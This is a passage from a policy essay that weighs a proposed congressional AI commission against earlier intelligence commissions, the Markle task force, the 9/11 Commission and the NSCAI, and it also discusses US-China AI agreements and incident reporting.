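How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what the two sides promise. A hotline needs almost no verification, because each side can judge a warning when it arrives. A promise to test models before release is harder to check, and a limit on the speed of AI development is harder still, because most of the relevant work takes place inside data centers and private offices. METR and Redwood had OpenAI's permission and six days on its premises, and they still could not say when the company knew about its agents. Chinese inspectors in California or American inspectors in Hangzhou would get far less help.

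Rivalry makes a broad agreement harder. If the United States is ahead, as Trump believes, a mutual slowdown could give up that lead, because China might secretly use the time to catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks, but that any arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Exchanging test methods is also risky, since a good test for a dangerous ability can help a rival learn how to produce it.

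The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China would probably ask for looser controls in return for serious limits on its own AI development. Lau and colleagues report that in November members of both parties sought stricter controls in the year-end defense bill. A president who traded chip controls for a safety agreement would face strong opposition from them.

These objections are much stronger against a treaty that limits AI development than against a hotline. A modest agreement could also fail, for instance if one side used the channel to deny responsibility for deliberate attacks, but the United States would still lose little by having listened.

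### What a commission could contribute

The president negotiates with foreign governments, and a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Democrats would therefore need about as many Republican votes to approve a treaty as to override a veto in the Senate. Baird's AI Commission could not negotiate agreements, and trying to would probably annoy the administration, whose cooperation it would need.

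The commission could work out which promises the United States would be able to verify. Intelligence agencies know what they can observe in China, chip makers know what their hardware can record, and AI developers know which inspections would expose their secrets. A commission whose members have security clearances could combine this knowledge and tell negotiators which limits are worth proposing. The congressional committee leaders on the commission could also say what they would accept in exchange, including on chip controls, before a president offered something Congress would reject.

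The commission's most practical task, however, would be to help design a federal incident-reporting law, which Congress could enact without any foreign government's agreement. An incident channel with Beijing or an agreement with the EU depends on what American officials know, and in July they had to rely on Hugging Face's complaint and OpenAI's willingness to explain. The commission could propose a definition of an incident for use in both the law and the talks with China, name the office that receives the reports, and decide how far to protect companies that file them. If Congress gave it subpoena power, it could also obtain the records that Hawley requested and test its draft rules against the full history of the July break-in.

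## The intelligence commission after the Cold War

Baird believes a commission could settle questions like these quickly, and she cites two precedents. She sat on the earlier one, the Aspin-Brown Commission, which reviewed the US intelligence agencies in 1995 and early 1996.

Baird presents the commission as an example of "rapid consensus" and credits it with "reorienting" the agencies toward terrorism years before most Americans understood how serious that threat would become. The commission's report and the recollections of two of its staff support some of her account, but not her claim that consensus was rapid.

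### Why Congress wanted a commission

The call to abolish the CIA came from Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan (D-New York), who argued that the agency's failure to predict the fall of the Soviet Union showed it was useless. Baird links to an article he published in The New York Times in May 1991, under a headline proposing that the State Department could do the CIA's job.

Other lawmakers wanted reform, and in 1992 the chairmen of both congressional intelligence committees proposed a major reorganization under a "Director of National Intelligence". But Robert Gates, then director of central intelligence, began making his own changes, and Congress settled for a law that mostly confirmed existing practice.

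Two failures then brought the subject back. In October 1993 a Somali warlord's fighters killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu, after US forces had badly underestimated them. In February 1994 the government arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA employee of 30 years who had been spying for Moscow since 1985. His disclosures led to the deaths of ten of the agency's most important Soviet sources.

Two members of the commission's staff later disagreed in print about which failure had led to it. Loch Johnson stresses Somalia in *The Aspin-Brown Intelligence Inquiry* (2004). Les Aspin had been defense secretary during the battle, and President Clinton fired him two months later. Aspin then became chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a civilian group, and wanted it to investigate what had gone wrong.

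Senator John Warner (R-Virginia) distrusted Aspin, a longtime critic of the CIA, and planned a separate inquiry by Congress. According to Johnson, Aspin broke the deadlock in September 1994 with a final offer of a joint panel of presidential and congressional appointees. Warner accepted, partly because Aspin agreed to appoint Britt Snider, the Senate intelligence committee's general counsel, as staff director.

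Snider (2005), in *A Different Angle on the Aspin-Brown Commission*, denies there was any such bargain. He writes that Congress acted because of Ames. Warner feared the case would strengthen hostility to the intelligence agencies, so he asked Clinton to appoint an independent commission. Clinton eventually declined, and Warner, annoyed, had Snider draft a provision creating one for the annual intelligence bill. By his account, the mixed membership was Warner's idea from the start. Aspin first approached Snider about the job in December, after the law had passed, and was considering at least one other candidate.

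The dates support Snider's account. The Aspin-Brown Commission's report records that the Senate voted 99–0 in August 1994 to create the commission, and that the House made only minor changes. The Senate vote came a month before the supposed bargain. The commission's own history also gives far more space to Ames than to Somalia, and Johnson concedes that most members were at first chiefly concerned with Ames and Moynihan's attack. Aspin and Warner may still have reached some understanding about who would serve, since Snider admits he did not know of their meetings in the summer of 1994.

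Johnson and Snider agree that Warner wanted a commission to protect the CIA. Snider writes that Warner presumed any review would confirm the need for the agencies. Johnson recalls Snider telling the staff early on, "Our goal is to sell intelligence." The Aspin-Brown Commission considered abolition, but its members wrote in *The Need to Maintain an Intelligence Capability*, the first chapter of their report, that keeping such a capability was "not a matter in serious dispute". By October 1995 even Moynihan had retreated from his proposal. Baird is right that the commission rejected abolition, but Warner, its main sponsor, had started from that conclusion.

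### How the commission worked

Clinton signed the law on October 14, 1994. It divided the 17 seats between the president's choices and those of congressional leaders, and set 19 issues for the members to consider. The first, according to the Aspin-Brown Commission's *Statutory Issue Cross Reference Index*, was how intelligence should support defense and foreign policy.

Congressional leaders made their appointments between late November and early January. The White House was so slow to make its appointments that The New York Times warned the panel might become "roadkill", because a House committee was preparing its own study. The members first met on February 3, 1995, and the commission officially began work on March 1.

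With help from the research organization RAND, the staff organized the inquiry around four questions:

1. What intelligence does the country need now that the Cold War is over?
2. What capabilities would provide it?
3. How do the existing capabilities compare?
4. What should change where they fall short?

Baird's question about the government's capabilities in AI follows much the same pattern.

From March to December the members met every month, usually for two days. They heard first from the agencies and then from the officials who used the agencies' reports. 84 witnesses testified, and the staff interviewed more than 200 other people. Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defense, told the members that he had about five minutes a day for intelligence reports, which gave him plenty of information but little insight.

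Baird asked one witness, the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, why some commissions succeed and others fail. He replied that success depended on the subject and the circumstances, and that hers suffered from a lack of public interest. An AI commission would have less trouble attracting public interest, at least if it began while the warnings of September 2026 were still fresh.

Aspin died of a stroke in May 1995. The vice chairman, former senator Warren Rudman, stood in for him but had a busy law practice. On July 13 the White House named Harold Brown, who had been defense secretary under President Carter, to replace Aspin. Johnson writes that the commission had little direction for the month before Brown arrived. Brown was forceful in meetings, but consulting work kept him away from Washington most of the time, including all of November.

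Some sitting lawmakers took part much more than others. Senator James Exon skipped almost every meeting, and both he and Warner missed the September retreat where members discussed what to recommend. Representatives Norman Dicks (D-Washington) and Porter Goss (R-Florida) argued over the drafts in detail. The committee leaders Baird wants on her commission would probably be busier than Exon was.

Insiders had influence despite the legal limit on their share of the president's appointees. Three commissioners and two senior staff members had ties to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Johnson thought this made it unlikely that the agency would lose control of that work. Dicks, whose home state was where spy satellites were built, helped defeat a subcommittee's proposal to cut intelligence spending by 15 percent over ten years. He may well have been right about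 the budget, but AI developers on Baird's commission would have a similar stake whenever it discussed their duties.

The members approved the report unanimously on February 2, 1996, though they had not resolved all their differences. They had argued about covert action, the budget and the powers of the director of central intelligence, and one senior staff member predicted that the result would be the "lowest common denominator". Wyche Fowler, a former Democratic senator, warned in January that people would read the draft as an "extraordinary apologia" for the agencies, but he signed the final version.

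### What the commission proposed and what changed

The hardest question was who should be in charge. The director of central intelligence ran the CIA and was supposed to coordinate a dozen other agencies, most of them in the Defense Department. According to the report's summary, agencies outside the director's control carried out more than 85 percent of the intelligence budget. The Aspin-Brown Commission considered giving the director direct authority over the Pentagon's national intelligence agencies but decided that this would be unwise. Its main recommendations were more modest:

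- The director would get two new deputies, one for the CIA and one for the other agencies, and more say over budgets and senior appointments.
- One committee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, would set priorities for intelligence. Another would direct the response to "global crime", including terrorism.
- Agencies would have one year in which to shed employees whose skills they no longer needed.
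- The CIA would take over the Pentagon's secret recruitment of human sources.
- The president would disclose the total intelligence budget.

The Aspin-Brown Commission (1996) delivered its report on March 1, 1996, along with draft documents to put its recommendations into effect. The New York Times called the report "anodyne" and wrote that the commission had shown "the spine of a rag doll".

Congress acted on some of the commission's recommendations later that year. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997 created new deputies for the director and gave the office that coordinated the agencies more staff and money. It also set up National Security Council committees on foreign intelligence and on "transnational threats", similar to the two the commission had proposed.

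But the Pentagon and the Armed Services Committees in both chambers blocked the stronger measures, including the transfer of human sources to the CIA. The results of the statutory changes in the mid-1990s "were not far-reaching", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004*. Neither Armed Services chairman had sat on the commission, which supports Baird's plan to include committee leaders. As members, the chairmen might have raised their objections early enough for the others to bargain with them.

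Johnson's closing assessment is more favorable than his account suggests. He calls the immediate effects on the agencies "negligible" but counts the commission among the key moments in the modern history of American intelligence. Some of its proposals became policy without a new law. The agencies reduced their staffs, and George Tenet, a later director, published the budget total for a time. The members also learned a great deal, which helped Goss when he became chairman of the House intelligence committee in 1997.

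Johnson's largest claim is that the Aspin-Brown Commission helped make a stronger intelligence director an acceptable idea, which the 9/11 Commission then put at the center of its proposals in 2004. That may be partly true, but the chairmen of the intelligence committees had already proposed such a director in 1992, and Aspin-Brown rejected the most important power the director would have needed. Johnson himself credits both Aspin-Brown and the attacks of September 11.

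Snider concedes that, in hindsight, the report can perhaps "be faulted" for not going far enough. He defends it as an accurate record of what the members believed at a time when intelligence was under attack and the task was to preserve it. I find that a fair defense. But Baird cites the commission as an example of government rethinking its own role, while Snider describes its members as practical people who were "not given to radical solutions".

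### Terrorism in the report

The Aspin-Brown Commission did take terrorism seriously. In its chapter *The Need for a Coordinated Response to Global Crime*, it classed terrorism as global crime, along with drug trafficking, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and international organized crime. It predicted that these activities would become more dangerous as the people behind them grew more sophisticated and used new technologies.

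The Aspin-Brown Commission proposed something less than "reorienting" the intelligence agencies. It wrote in *The Role of Intelligence* that their core missions had "remained relatively constant" since the Cold War. Supporting diplomacy, military operations and defense planning would still come first. Countering terrorism was one of several missions it described as increasingly important.

Much of the turn away from Cold War targets had also happened before the commission met. By 1994, only about 15 percent of CIA resources were devoted to Russia, according to Johnson's book *Bombs, Bugs, Drugs, and Thugs*. The government had begun working against the new terrorism by then. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* starts its account of that work with the February 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. The Aspin-Brown Commission noted that the president had already issued a directive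 naming international terrorism as a threat to national security.

The commission's members wrote that most Americans had already come to worry mainly about "more insidious assaults which hit closer to home" rather than a military offensive from abroad. They mentioned the World Trade Center bombing and the 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway.

Baird could fairly reply that people who feared another bombing did not foresee anything on the scale of September 11, and her wording is about how serious the threat "would become". But there is little sign that the commission foresaw an attack on that scale either. After the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, Aspin asked an aide to study the country's defenses against terrorism. A CIA specialist told the aide that someone would probably one day fill an airplane with explosives and dive it into a target. The commission's chapter on global crime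 does not mention such an attack.

The same chapter contains better evidence of foresight, which Baird leaves out of her essay. The FBI complained that intelligence agencies withheld reports or attached so many restrictions that investigators could not use them. The agencies complained that the FBI did not share what it learned from criminal cases. The Aspin-Brown Commission concluded that the government could not fight global crime effectively unless the two sides pooled their information. It recommended better procedures for sharing and wanted intelligence agencies to be free to collect information on foreigners abroad at law enforcement's request.

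Baird led the task force on intelligence and law enforcement, so she can claim some credit for this part of the report. It is also the part closest to her question about information sharing in AI.

Identifying the problem correctly did not lead to enough action, though. In a passage on how little the inquiry had affected the agencies, Johnson includes counterterrorism among the subjects that received little attention. Congress had created the committee on transnational threats, but a White House committee could not by itself make the FBI and the CIA trust each other.

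### How rapid the consensus was

The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Congress created the commission almost five years later, and the report appeared more than six years after the wall fell and more than four after the Soviet Union dissolved. Even counting only from the law that created it, the commission took far longer than the six months Baird would allow for a first report.

| Stage | Date | Time since the law |
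|---|---|---|
| Clinton signs the law | October 14, 1994 | – |
| First meeting | February 3, 1995 | Almost 4 months |
| Operations officially begin | March 1, 1995 | 4½ months |
| Members begin to narrow the issues | September 1995 | About 11 months |
| Unanimous vote on the report | February 2, 1996 | 15½ months |
| Report delivered | March 1, 1996 | 16½ months |

In mid-April 1995, six months after the law was enacted, the members had heard only their first briefings and the staff was still interviewing people. Six months after operations began, they were just starting to choose among options. Aspin's death delayed them somewhat, but the law had always set a March 1996 deadline, and they met it exactly.

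A year was reasonable for a review of 13 intelligence agencies. An AI commission might need less time, because lawmakers have already drafted many of the options it would consider. But it would still have to appoint members, get them security clearances, hear evidence and produce a plan, and Baird's precedent is not an example of a commission doing all that in six months.

Members from both parties signed the same report, but they agreed most firmly on keeping the CIA, which hardly anyone in Congress was still trying to abolish. They agreed on the director's powers by proposing little that would threaten the Pentagon, and the Pentagon and its allies in Congress still rejected some of what they proposed.

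Not everyone wanted a quick inquiry. Johnson reports that midway through, a senior staff member described the whole exercise as a matter of "gaining time". Just before the report came out, Warner noted with satisfaction that calls for cuts in intelligence had faded, and he told Brown that the commission had achieved its original objective. For the CIA's defenders, a delay that let public anger cool was a success. Baird wants Congress to act on AI while the alarm is fresh, so a similar delay would defeat her purpose.

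## The Markle task force and the 9/11 Commission

Baird's second precedent comes closer to the speed she wants. By her account, it began with the Markle task force, which she co-chaired. In its first six months, the task force laid out a plan to move intelligence agencies from a "need to know" to a "need to share" approach to information. Agencies began carrying out its recommendations, the 9/11 Commission incorporated them over the next 20 months, and, she writes, they "became law in the new Congress".

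The task force worked quickly, and the 9/11 Commission used its ideas. But agencies had adopted much less of the blueprint than Baird suggests, and an outgoing Congress passed the law in its last weeks.

### Six months of private work

The task force had 32 members besides its two chairs, according to its first report, the Markle Foundation's *Protecting America's Freedom in the Information Age* (2002). The members included former defense officials, executives from Microsoft and Sun Microsystems, civil liberties advocates, the governor of Utah and Eric Holder, later attorney general. None was a sitting member of Congress. The executive director was Philip Zelikow of the University of Virginia.

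The members first met in April 2002, divided into three working groups, met again in July and published their report on October 7. They worked this fast partly because they had a narrower job than the 9/11 Commission. They asked what information the government needed to prevent another attack and how it should handle that information, and did not investigate the September 11 attacks themselves.

Baird wants an official commission to produce a first report in six months, but in this precedent only the private Markle task force worked at that pace. The 9/11 Commission published its report almost 20 months after the law creating it was signed.

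Baird writes that Markle acted "in the absence of a government commission". That is correct, but the House and Senate intelligence committees were already investigating the attacks in 2002 through their Joint Inquiry. Some Republicans cited it as a reason not to create a commission.

The October report's main recommendation was that the planned Department of Homeland Security, not the FBI, lead the analysis of intelligence gathered inside the country. The task force argued that police collect evidence to convict people, while intelligence analysts need to warn of events before they happen.

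They also wanted a decentralized network instead of one big database in Washington. The FBI had 11,500 agents, but the country had more than 50 times as many state and local police officers, who were more likely to meet a terrorist. Yet the Bush administration's $38 billion request for homeland security included only $200 million for integrating information, and Congress was cutting even that.

### From "need to know" to "need to share"

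Under a "need to know" rule, officials can see secret information only after showing that their job requires it. The rule limits the damage a spy or a careless employee can do. But someone must decide in advance who will need the information, and before September 11 officials often could not have known who would.

The task force illustrated the consequences with two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. In late August 2001 they bought tickets for American Airlines Flight 77 under their real names. Both names were by then on a State Department watch list, partly because the two men had attended a terrorist meeting in Malaysia, but nobody checked the ticket sales against that list. Senator Joseph Lieberman (D-Connecticut) later told the Senate that the aviation authorities' own no-fly list contained no more than 20 names, according to the Congressional Record's *Statements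 on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2004).

A match on the two names could have led investigators to others:

1. Shared addresses connected the pair to three more hijackers, including Mohamed Atta, who flew the first plane into the World Trade Center.
2. A shared frequent-flier number led to a sixth man.
3. Atta's telephone numbers led to five more.
4. A list of people with expired visas contained another hijacker, through whom analysts could have found the rest.

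The example shows that the government and the airlines held the necessary facts, but not that officials would have stopped the attacks. Whoever built the example already knew which connections mattered, and many innocent people also share addresses. The task force took the example from work by a company that developed software for making such matches and so had an interest in the conclusion. Still, the first step was only a comparison of two lists, which didn't require sophisticated software.

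In its 2002 report, the task force did not treat "need to know" as the main problem, and even wanted agencies to show a "focused and demonstrable need to know" before they mined large collections of data. It attacked that rule directly in its second report, the Markle Foundation's *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (December 2003). Baird therefore credits the first six months with an argument that the task force developed fully only after 20 months.

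The 9/11 Commission later described how agencies could share intelligence more widely without exposing every secret. An agency would separate the facts in a report from the sources and methods behind them. For example, if the National Security Agency intercepted a call and learned that a man planned to fly to Los Angeles, it could put his name and destination where many officials could find them and keep the details of the interception in a restricted file. A border officer who found the name and needed more information could request it. The network would apply fixed rules to allow or deny access, and would record who had asked.

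Wider sharing also creates more chances for abuse, so the task force drafted safeguards that it wanted the president to issue as public rules:

- Agencies could use the data only for purposes relevant to terrorism.
- They could not keep or pass on information about American citizens unless it was demonstrably relevant to terrorism.
- Audits and access records would help supervisors find misuse.
- Where possible, agencies would search companies' databases without copying them into their own.
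- The government would set procedures for getting a person's name off a watch list.

Regulators who receive AI incident reports would face a similar problem, but with trade secrets instead of intelligence sources. In a part of the report that several agencies could read, a company could state that a safeguard had failed, and it could describe its unreleased model in a restricted part. Dividing reports this way is probably the most useful idea the AI Commission could borrow from the Markle task force.

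### Did agencies carry it out?

Baird writes that agencies "across the government" began implementing the recommendations. But in December 2003, more than a year after the first report, her own task force found that the sharing of terrorism information between levels of government had improved only marginally and "remains haphazard". The president had not issued the rules the task force wanted, and each agency was making its own decisions about privacy.

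Its main recommendation had already suffered a setback. In January 2003 President George W. Bush announced a new Terrorist Threat Integration Center under the director of central intelligence. The center took over much of the analysis that the task force had wanted Homeland Security to do, and its overlap with the department confused state and local officials.

Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) agreed that information sharing was poor. In April 2003 they found that nine agencies kept 12 separate watch lists, with different rules for sharing the names. In August they warned that badly coordinated sharing could let clues to an attack go unnoticed. The task force cited both audits.

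It did record some progress. The government was about to open a center to consolidate the watch lists, and the attorney general had told the FBI to share information as fully as the law allowed. These steps were in line with the blueprint, though agencies might have taken them anyway after September 11.

In *How to Do It?*, a chapter of its July 2004 final report, the 9/11 Commission praised Markle's "outstanding conceptual framework" for a trusted information network but added that the framework "has not yet been converted into action". The latter statement directly contradicts Baird's account.

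### The fight to create the 9/11 Commission

Lieberman and Senator John McCain (R-Arizona) drafted a bill in December 2001 to create a commission. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney opposed it. Bush argued in May 2002 that the country was still at war and that it was important not to hamper its ability to fight, as PBS NewsHour's *President Bush Opposes Sept. 11 Commission* (2002) reported.

Relatives of the victims changed the politics, calling a rally in Washington in June to demand an independent inquiry. In July the House voted 219 to 188 for a commission, with only 25 Republicans in favor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Panel to Probe Spy Agency Failures*. The Senate approved one by 90 to 8 on September 24. By then the White House no longer opposed a commission in principle.

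Negotiators announced a deal in October, but it collapsed the next day. Fox News reported that the White House still disagreed with the families and congressional leaders about who would lead the commission and about its power to issue subpoenas. Bush signed the law on November 27, 2002, more than 14 months after the attacks.

The U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* balanced the two parties on the 9/11 Commission. The president chose the chair, and Democratic leaders chose the vice chair. Party leaders in each chamber appointed the other eight members, and no party could have more than five of the ten seats. A subpoena needed the agreement of the chair and the vice chair, or the votes of six members, so neither party could issue one alone.

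The law also barred anyone who worked for federal, state or local government from serving on the 9/11 Commission. Baird, by contrast, wants the leaders of congressional committees to serve on the AI Commission. The 9/11 Commission had to judge how well Congress had overseen the intelligence agencies, so sitting lawmakers would have been judging themselves. That conflict would be milder on an AI commission, which would have less past conduct to judge, but the precedent she cites still doesn't support including lawmakers.

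Bush chose Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, as chair of the 9/11 Commission, and Democratic leaders chose the former senator George Mitchell as vice chair. Both resigned within weeks, citing potential conflicts of interest. Mitchell did not want to cut his ties to his law firm, according to *Birth of the 9/11 Commission*. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor of New Jersey, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman from Indiana, replaced them. If outside business ties led both men to resign, giving AI executives seats on a commission would cause far more controversy.

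The other members included Slade Gorton, a former Republican senator who had served on the Markle task force, and Tim Roemer, who had sponsored the House amendment for a commission. Zelikow became executive director, the job he had held at Markle. Baird's claim of a "jump start" is believable because Zelikow, who ran the commission's staff, already knew Markle's proposals well. His role at Markle also means that the commission's praise for Markle was not entirely independent.

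### Money, documents and the deadline

The law gave the commission $3 million and 18 months. Its members soon warned that $3 million was too little for a thorough review and asked for $11 million more. Government Technology reported that the White House offered $9 million, but Congress granted the full request. The budget eventually reached $15 million. Congress also told the commission to begin with the Joint Inquiry's findings, which saved it from repeating some of the work on intelligence.

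Members waited months for security clearances and could not read many of the documents they needed in the meantime. Senator Tom Daschle (D-South Dakota) complained that some agencies refused access and that others insisted on having an official present at interviews. Daschle and Lieberman were Democrats criticizing a Republican president in an election year, but Republicans complained too. "We've gotten everything we've asked for, but always after a lot of resistance", Gorton said, according to KRDO.

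The sharpest dispute was over the president's daily intelligence briefings. The White House let only a few representatives of the commission read them, and at first would not let the other members see the representatives' notes. In the end, a four-person team read every item the commission had requested and briefed the others from a 7,000-word summary.

By March 2004 the 9/11 Commission had obtained more than two million pages and interviewed over 1,000 people in ten countries, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the 9-11 Commission*. It had issued only three subpoenas, to the Federal Aviation Administration, the Defense Department and New York City, and all three recipients settled without going to court. Its subpoena power probably helped even when unused, because officials knew they might be forced to comply.

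The delays made the original deadline of May 27, 2004, impossible to meet. In January the members asked for at least 60 more days. The families wanted seven and a half months, and Lieberman and McCain introduced a bill to allow it. House Speaker Dennis Hastert (R-Illinois) opposed any extension. He wanted Congress to have time to act on the recommendations, and he feared that a summer report would be used for political attacks during the campaign.

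Bush reversed himself and supported a two-month extension in early February. Hastert dropped his opposition at the end of the month, after two senators threatened to hold up a highway bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Speaker Will Yield on 9/11 Panel Report*. The new deadline, July 26, was the first day of the Democratic convention.

Lieberman said the White House had bargained in 2002 to give the 9/11 Commission as little time as possible. Baird wants a six-month deadline for the AI commission so that Congress can act soon, but a short deadline also helps an administration that dislikes the inquiry, because officials can delay documents until time runs out. The 9/11 Commission overcame this problem because Congress extended its deadline. A six-month AI commission would need its clearances and access to documents settled almost from the first day.

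### What passed into the report and the law

The 9/11 Commission published its report on July 22, 2004, with 41 recommendations that all ten members supported. Markle's influence is easiest to see in the passage on sharing information. The task force had written in 2003 that the old system assumed officials could know in advance who would need a piece of information, and that it treated the risk of disclosure as outweighing the benefit of sharing. The commission made both points in very similar language. It also borrowed the idea of guidelines that "empower and constrain" officials, and it credited Markle for the network.

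On August 27, Bush ordered agencies to give the "highest priority" to exchanging terrorism information. Congress then created a sharing network, the Information Sharing Environment, in section 1016 of the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The law gave the president 270 days to issue guidelines for providing information "in its most shareable form", separated from its sources and methods. It also required him to issue privacy guidelines in consultation with a new civil liberties board. The Markle Foundation said these provisions "largely mirror" its recommendations, and a comparison of the texts supports that claim.

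Other parts of the reform had different origins.

| Idea | Markle task force | 9/11 Commission | 2004 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decentralized network for sharing | Proposed in 2002, with more detail in 2003 | Endorsed it | Created the Information Sharing Environment |
| Presidential rules to protect privacy | Proposed in 2002 | Endorsed them | Required them |
| Lead agency for analyzing domestic threats | Homeland Security | A national counterterrorism center | Created the National Counterterrorism Center |
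| Head of the intelligence agencies | Left the existing director in place | A new national intelligence director | Created the director of national intelligence |

The law's best-known change, the new director, was an idea older than either panel and did not come from Markle. By the time the commission reported, members of both parties had introduced bills to reorganize intelligence. Baird's account of how the law came about therefore describes the information-sharing part fairly well but leaves out where much of the rest came from.

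The commission had less success in changing Congress. It wanted either a joint committee on intelligence or a committee in each chamber with power over both intelligence policy and funding. It warned that few things in Washington were harder to change than committee jurisdictions, and Congress adopted neither option. An AI commission that proposed a single committee for AI could expect the same resistance, even with committee leaders among its members.

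Bush signed the law on December 17, 2004. The same Congress that received the report in July passed the law after the November election, before its successor met in January 2005. Baird's phrase "in the new Congress" wrongly suggests that newly elected lawmakers took up the recommendations. This Congress was new compared with the one in office when Markle published its first report in October 2002, but it had existed for almost two years when it passed the law.

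Baird uses the example to argue that a commission can prepare a new Congress to regulate AI by spring, but the law came 26 months after Markle's first report and 39 months after the attacks.

### Why Congress acted

Congress turned the 9/11 Commission's main recommendations into law in less than five months, after similar proposals had failed for decades. According to the commission, earlier plans failed partly because presidents did not support them or because the defense secretary or the director of central intelligence opposed them.

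The election made it politically risky to oppose the recommendations. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, endorsed them almost immediately, and Bush came out for a national intelligence director on August 2. The report got caught up in the campaign, as Hastert had feared, but this helped the bill. If the families had won their longer extension, the report could have arrived in January 2005, when the candidates no longer had a reason to compete over it. The Congress elected in November 2026 will not face voters again until late 2028, so a report in mid-2027 would come without that kind of pressure.

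The report's unanimity also helped. Five Republicans and five Democrats had signed it, so neither party could easily dismiss it as an attack. The Aspin-Brown Commission had been unanimous as well, but the 9/11 Commission proposed a much stronger director. Supporters of the Pentagon fought the proposal. Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, helped stall the bill in November because he thought it could weaken commanders' control of battlefield intelligence. Congress passed it in December after negotiators added language to protect the military chain of command.

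The commissioners also kept campaigning. On August 10, Kean and Hamilton testified at the first of four hearings that the House Armed Services Committee had scheduled over two days. The commission closed on August 21, but its former members continued privately through the 9/11 Public Discourse Project. It ran until the end of 2005, according to Indiana University's *Lee H. Hamilton 9/11 Commission Papers, 2003-2005*. Baird does not say who would do this work for the AI Commission. Its lawmakers could campaign inside Congress, but they would also have other bills and loyalties to consider.

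None of this would have happened the same way without the attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people. The victims' families spoke with an authority that no lobbyist had, and Daschle told the Senate that the commission would not have existed without them. Even with their support, Congress needed more than a year to overcome the president's resistance.

AI has produced warnings and some alarming incidents, but no disaster comparable to 9/11 and no large group of bereaved families demanding answers. If President Trump opposed an AI commission, its supporters would therefore have much less leverage over him. Baird sensibly hopes the country will act before a catastrophe, but in the precedent she cites, Congress was responding to one that had already happened.

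The Bush administration had reason to fear an inquiry into what it had known before the 9/11 attacks. An AI commission would threaten the current administration less if it mostly looked ahead and spent little time on past decisions such as the export controls of June 2026.

### How well sharing worked afterward

Agencies were slow to change after the law passed. A year later, The Vindicator's *9/11 panel* reported Kean as saying that gaps in sharing persisted among agencies protective of their turf. In 2006 the Markle task force wrote that trusted sharing remained "more of an aspiration than a reality". The Markle Foundation (2009) still thought the country was vulnerable because the government could not "connect the dots".

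Safeguards for civil liberties also lagged. Markle warned in 2009 that these liberties were at risk because intelligence collection had grown while the government still lacked common policies to protect them. The civil liberties board created by the 2004 law had been inactive since 2008 because its seats were vacant, and the president did not nominate five new members until December 2011, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance.

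In 2011 Baird and Jeffrey Smith, another member of the task force, told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that government culture had shifted toward sharing and that "some segments" had made progress. The office in charge of the network reported to Congress that year that it had met many of its early goals, though this was its own assessment.

The GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, gave a more independent assessment. In January 2005, a month after the law took effect, it put terrorism information sharing on its list of government activities at high risk of failure. It kept it there until 2017, more than 14 years after Markle published its six-month blueprint.

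## Earlier commissions and task forces on AI

Baird takes both of her precedents from intelligence. Her essay does not mention that Congress has already had a commission on AI, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which worked from 2019 to 2021. Since then, lawmakers have proposed a second commission and written long reports on AI. These efforts are a more direct test of her proposal than her two precedents, and some of the people involved in them are now writing the bills in Congress.

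### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the NSCAI in the annual defense bill that President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. The law gave it six months to produce its first report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New “Commission on AI”* (2018). Baird would allow the same period. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) explained that the commission had a budget of $10 million and was to produce two annual reports after the first, then close in October 2020.

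The NSCAI's initial report was due in February 2019, but its members first met on March 11, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that later sued the commission. The report came out in July, about 11 months after the law that created the commission. The members took less than five months of that time, so the delay came mainly from setting up the commission. Congress later gave the NSCAI an extra year, and the commission approved its final report on March 1, 2021.

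The chairs and ranking minority members of six congressional committees appointed 12 of the 15 members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The secretary of defense appointed two and the secretary of commerce one. None of the 15 was a sitting lawmaker. Letting committee leaders choose members gave the committees a stake in the commission without taking up the leaders' time. Baird could propose the same arrangement instead of seating the leaders themselves.

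Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, and senior figures from Microsoft and Google's cloud business. Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services, was also a member. His reported warning about an Anthropic model preceded the export controls of June 2026. The remaining members came mostly from research institutes, universities and government.

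#### What it was asked and what it recommended

Congress asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence how to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defense. The mandate covered risk under two items on a longer list, ethics and the dangers of military use. In 2020, three research and advocacy groups concerned with AI risk (the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI) urged the commission to also consider pandemics and other threats outside traditional national security.

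The preface to the NSCAI's 756-page *Final Report* describes it as a strategy for "winning the AI era" and says the commissioners reached consensus on it. The *Final Report* recommends new schools to train technologists for government service and far more federal spending on AI research.

They also recommended that agencies assess the risks of AI systems, that an independent auditor check those systems, and that a task force propose legal restrictions on their use. These safeguards concerned the government's own use of AI. EPIC complained that the report proposed no binding limits for Congress to enact and did not support a ban on autonomous weapons.

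The NSCAI spent two years on part of Baird's first question, about the government's capabilities, and on international cooperation, which overlaps with her fourth. It did not give the same attention to her second question, about what AI developers owe the public.

#### What became law

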